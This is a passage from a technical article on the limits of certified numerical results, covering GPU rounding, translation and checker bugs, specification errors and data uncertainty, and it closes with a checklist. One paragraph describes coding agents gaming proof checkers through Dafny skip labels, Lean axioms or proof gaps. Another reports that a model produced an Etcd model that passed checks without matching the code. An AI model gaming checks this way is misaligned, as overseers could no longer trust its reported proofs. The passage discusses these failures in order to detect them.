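Even a proof about machine code assumes that the chip follows a particular model of arithmetic. For basic operations on ordinary processors, IEEE 754 makes this a fairly safe assumption. The matrix units in GPUs are less predictable, since manufacturers only partly document their internal rounding.

Truncation, which drops the extra digits, can cause an error of up to 2u per operation instead of u. When the terms are positive, the errors also all have the same sign. In single precision, the gap between 1 and the next larger number is 2u. If a program starts with 1 and adds 1.9u a million times, the exact sum is about 1.113. Rounding to nearest gives 1.119, because each addition increases the sum by 2u. On a unit that truncates after every addition, the sum stays at 1. The error of 0.113 is larger than the 0.071 that the dot-product bound allows, so the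 theorem is false for that unit.

The two NVIDIA GPUs that Shi measured appeared to truncate once every 8 or 16 products. This makes the error build up more slowly, and if everything between truncations were exact, the usual worst-case bound would still hold. But a proof would have to assume that exactness, and measurements on selected inputs can't establish it. Truncation is a bigger problem for probabilistic bounds, because they assume that the errors average to zero.

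A second project at LLNL, led by Ignacio Laguna, plans to model the short, nonstandard number formats of AI hardware in order to predict overflow and division by zero before the laboratory moves its codes to such machines. In the meantime, someone who needs only one answer can compute it on the GPU and run the certificate's checker on an ordinary processor. The GPU's rounding may make the answer worse, but it can't make the checker accept a false bound.

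### Translators, solvers and checkers

Code usually passes through several programs before anything is proved about it, and a bug in any of them can invalidate the result. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) uses one set of tools to translate Rust into Lean and another to find proofs. Lean's checker examines every proof, so users don't have to trust the provers, but they do have to trust the translation tools, because the proofs are about the translated code and Lean can't check that it matches the original Rust.

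The risk is greater if a language model does the translation. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Claude, when asked to model Etcd, a widely used database, essentially reproduced the published description of the algorithm behind it. The resulting model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. They recommend a translator with fixed rules, partly because correcting one faulty rule corrects every later translation. They also suggest running the original and the translation on the same generated inputs, which doesn't prove them equal but catches some mistakes with little effort.

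Specifications contain bugs even in carefully verified software. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports three bugs in verified code from Cryspen, the company behind the cryptographic library libcrux. Cryspen wrote in February 2026 that nobody had found any. Two of the three were in the mathematical specification of an encryption method, and the third was in a correctness proof that the documentation described as complete.

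The software that runs a verified program can fail too. The kirancodes.me post *who watches the watchers* describes random testing of a verified version of zlib, a compression library. The tests exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. Numerical tools have had similar bugs. For example, FPTaylor had missing brackets that were found only with HOL Light.

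Coding agents add a further difficulty because they may search for anything the checker accepts. Dafny, for example, has labels that tell the verifier to skip a proof, and Lean lets users add axioms or leave gaps in proofs. A simple scan can find these. A discussion of *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* points to the comparator, a newer Lean tool meant to withstand deliberate cheating. Important results are also worth checking with a second checker that shares as little code as possible with the first.

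### Wrong equations and wrong data

Finally, a certificate does not prove that the equations describe the intended problem. If an engineer models a bridge as Ax = b, a certificate for the solution does not show that A describes the bridge correctly. A proof that *spectroxide*, the simulation of the early universe, solved its faulty temperature equation to sixteen digits would have been correct, but it would not have revealed the mistake in the equation.

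Errors in the data can also be much larger than the certified error. At b = 2.0001, the condition number is 100, so measuring b to one part in a million leaves the root uncertain by about one part in ten thousand. The rewritten formula's rounding error is at most about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵, so a user who sees only the rounding error will trust about ten digits too many.

### A checklist for reading a certificate

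1. Read the formal statement itself. Does it limit the error, or only promise that the program ends or stays in range?
2. Find a realistic input that meets every assumption. Has anyone shown that all the intended inputs do?
3. Try a known wrong answer. Does the requirement reject it?
4. Note which errors the bound includes. Does it cover discretisation error as well as rounding?
5. Check whether the proof covers the source code, a translation or the compiled program. If it stops before the compiled program, which compiler and options does it allow?
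6. Compare the arithmetic in the proof with the hardware. Does any part run on a matrix unit?
7. List the translators, solvers, checkers and extra axioms that have to be right. Has a second tool confirmed the result?
8. Ask where the equations and data came from, and multiply the relative uncertainty in the data by the condition number.
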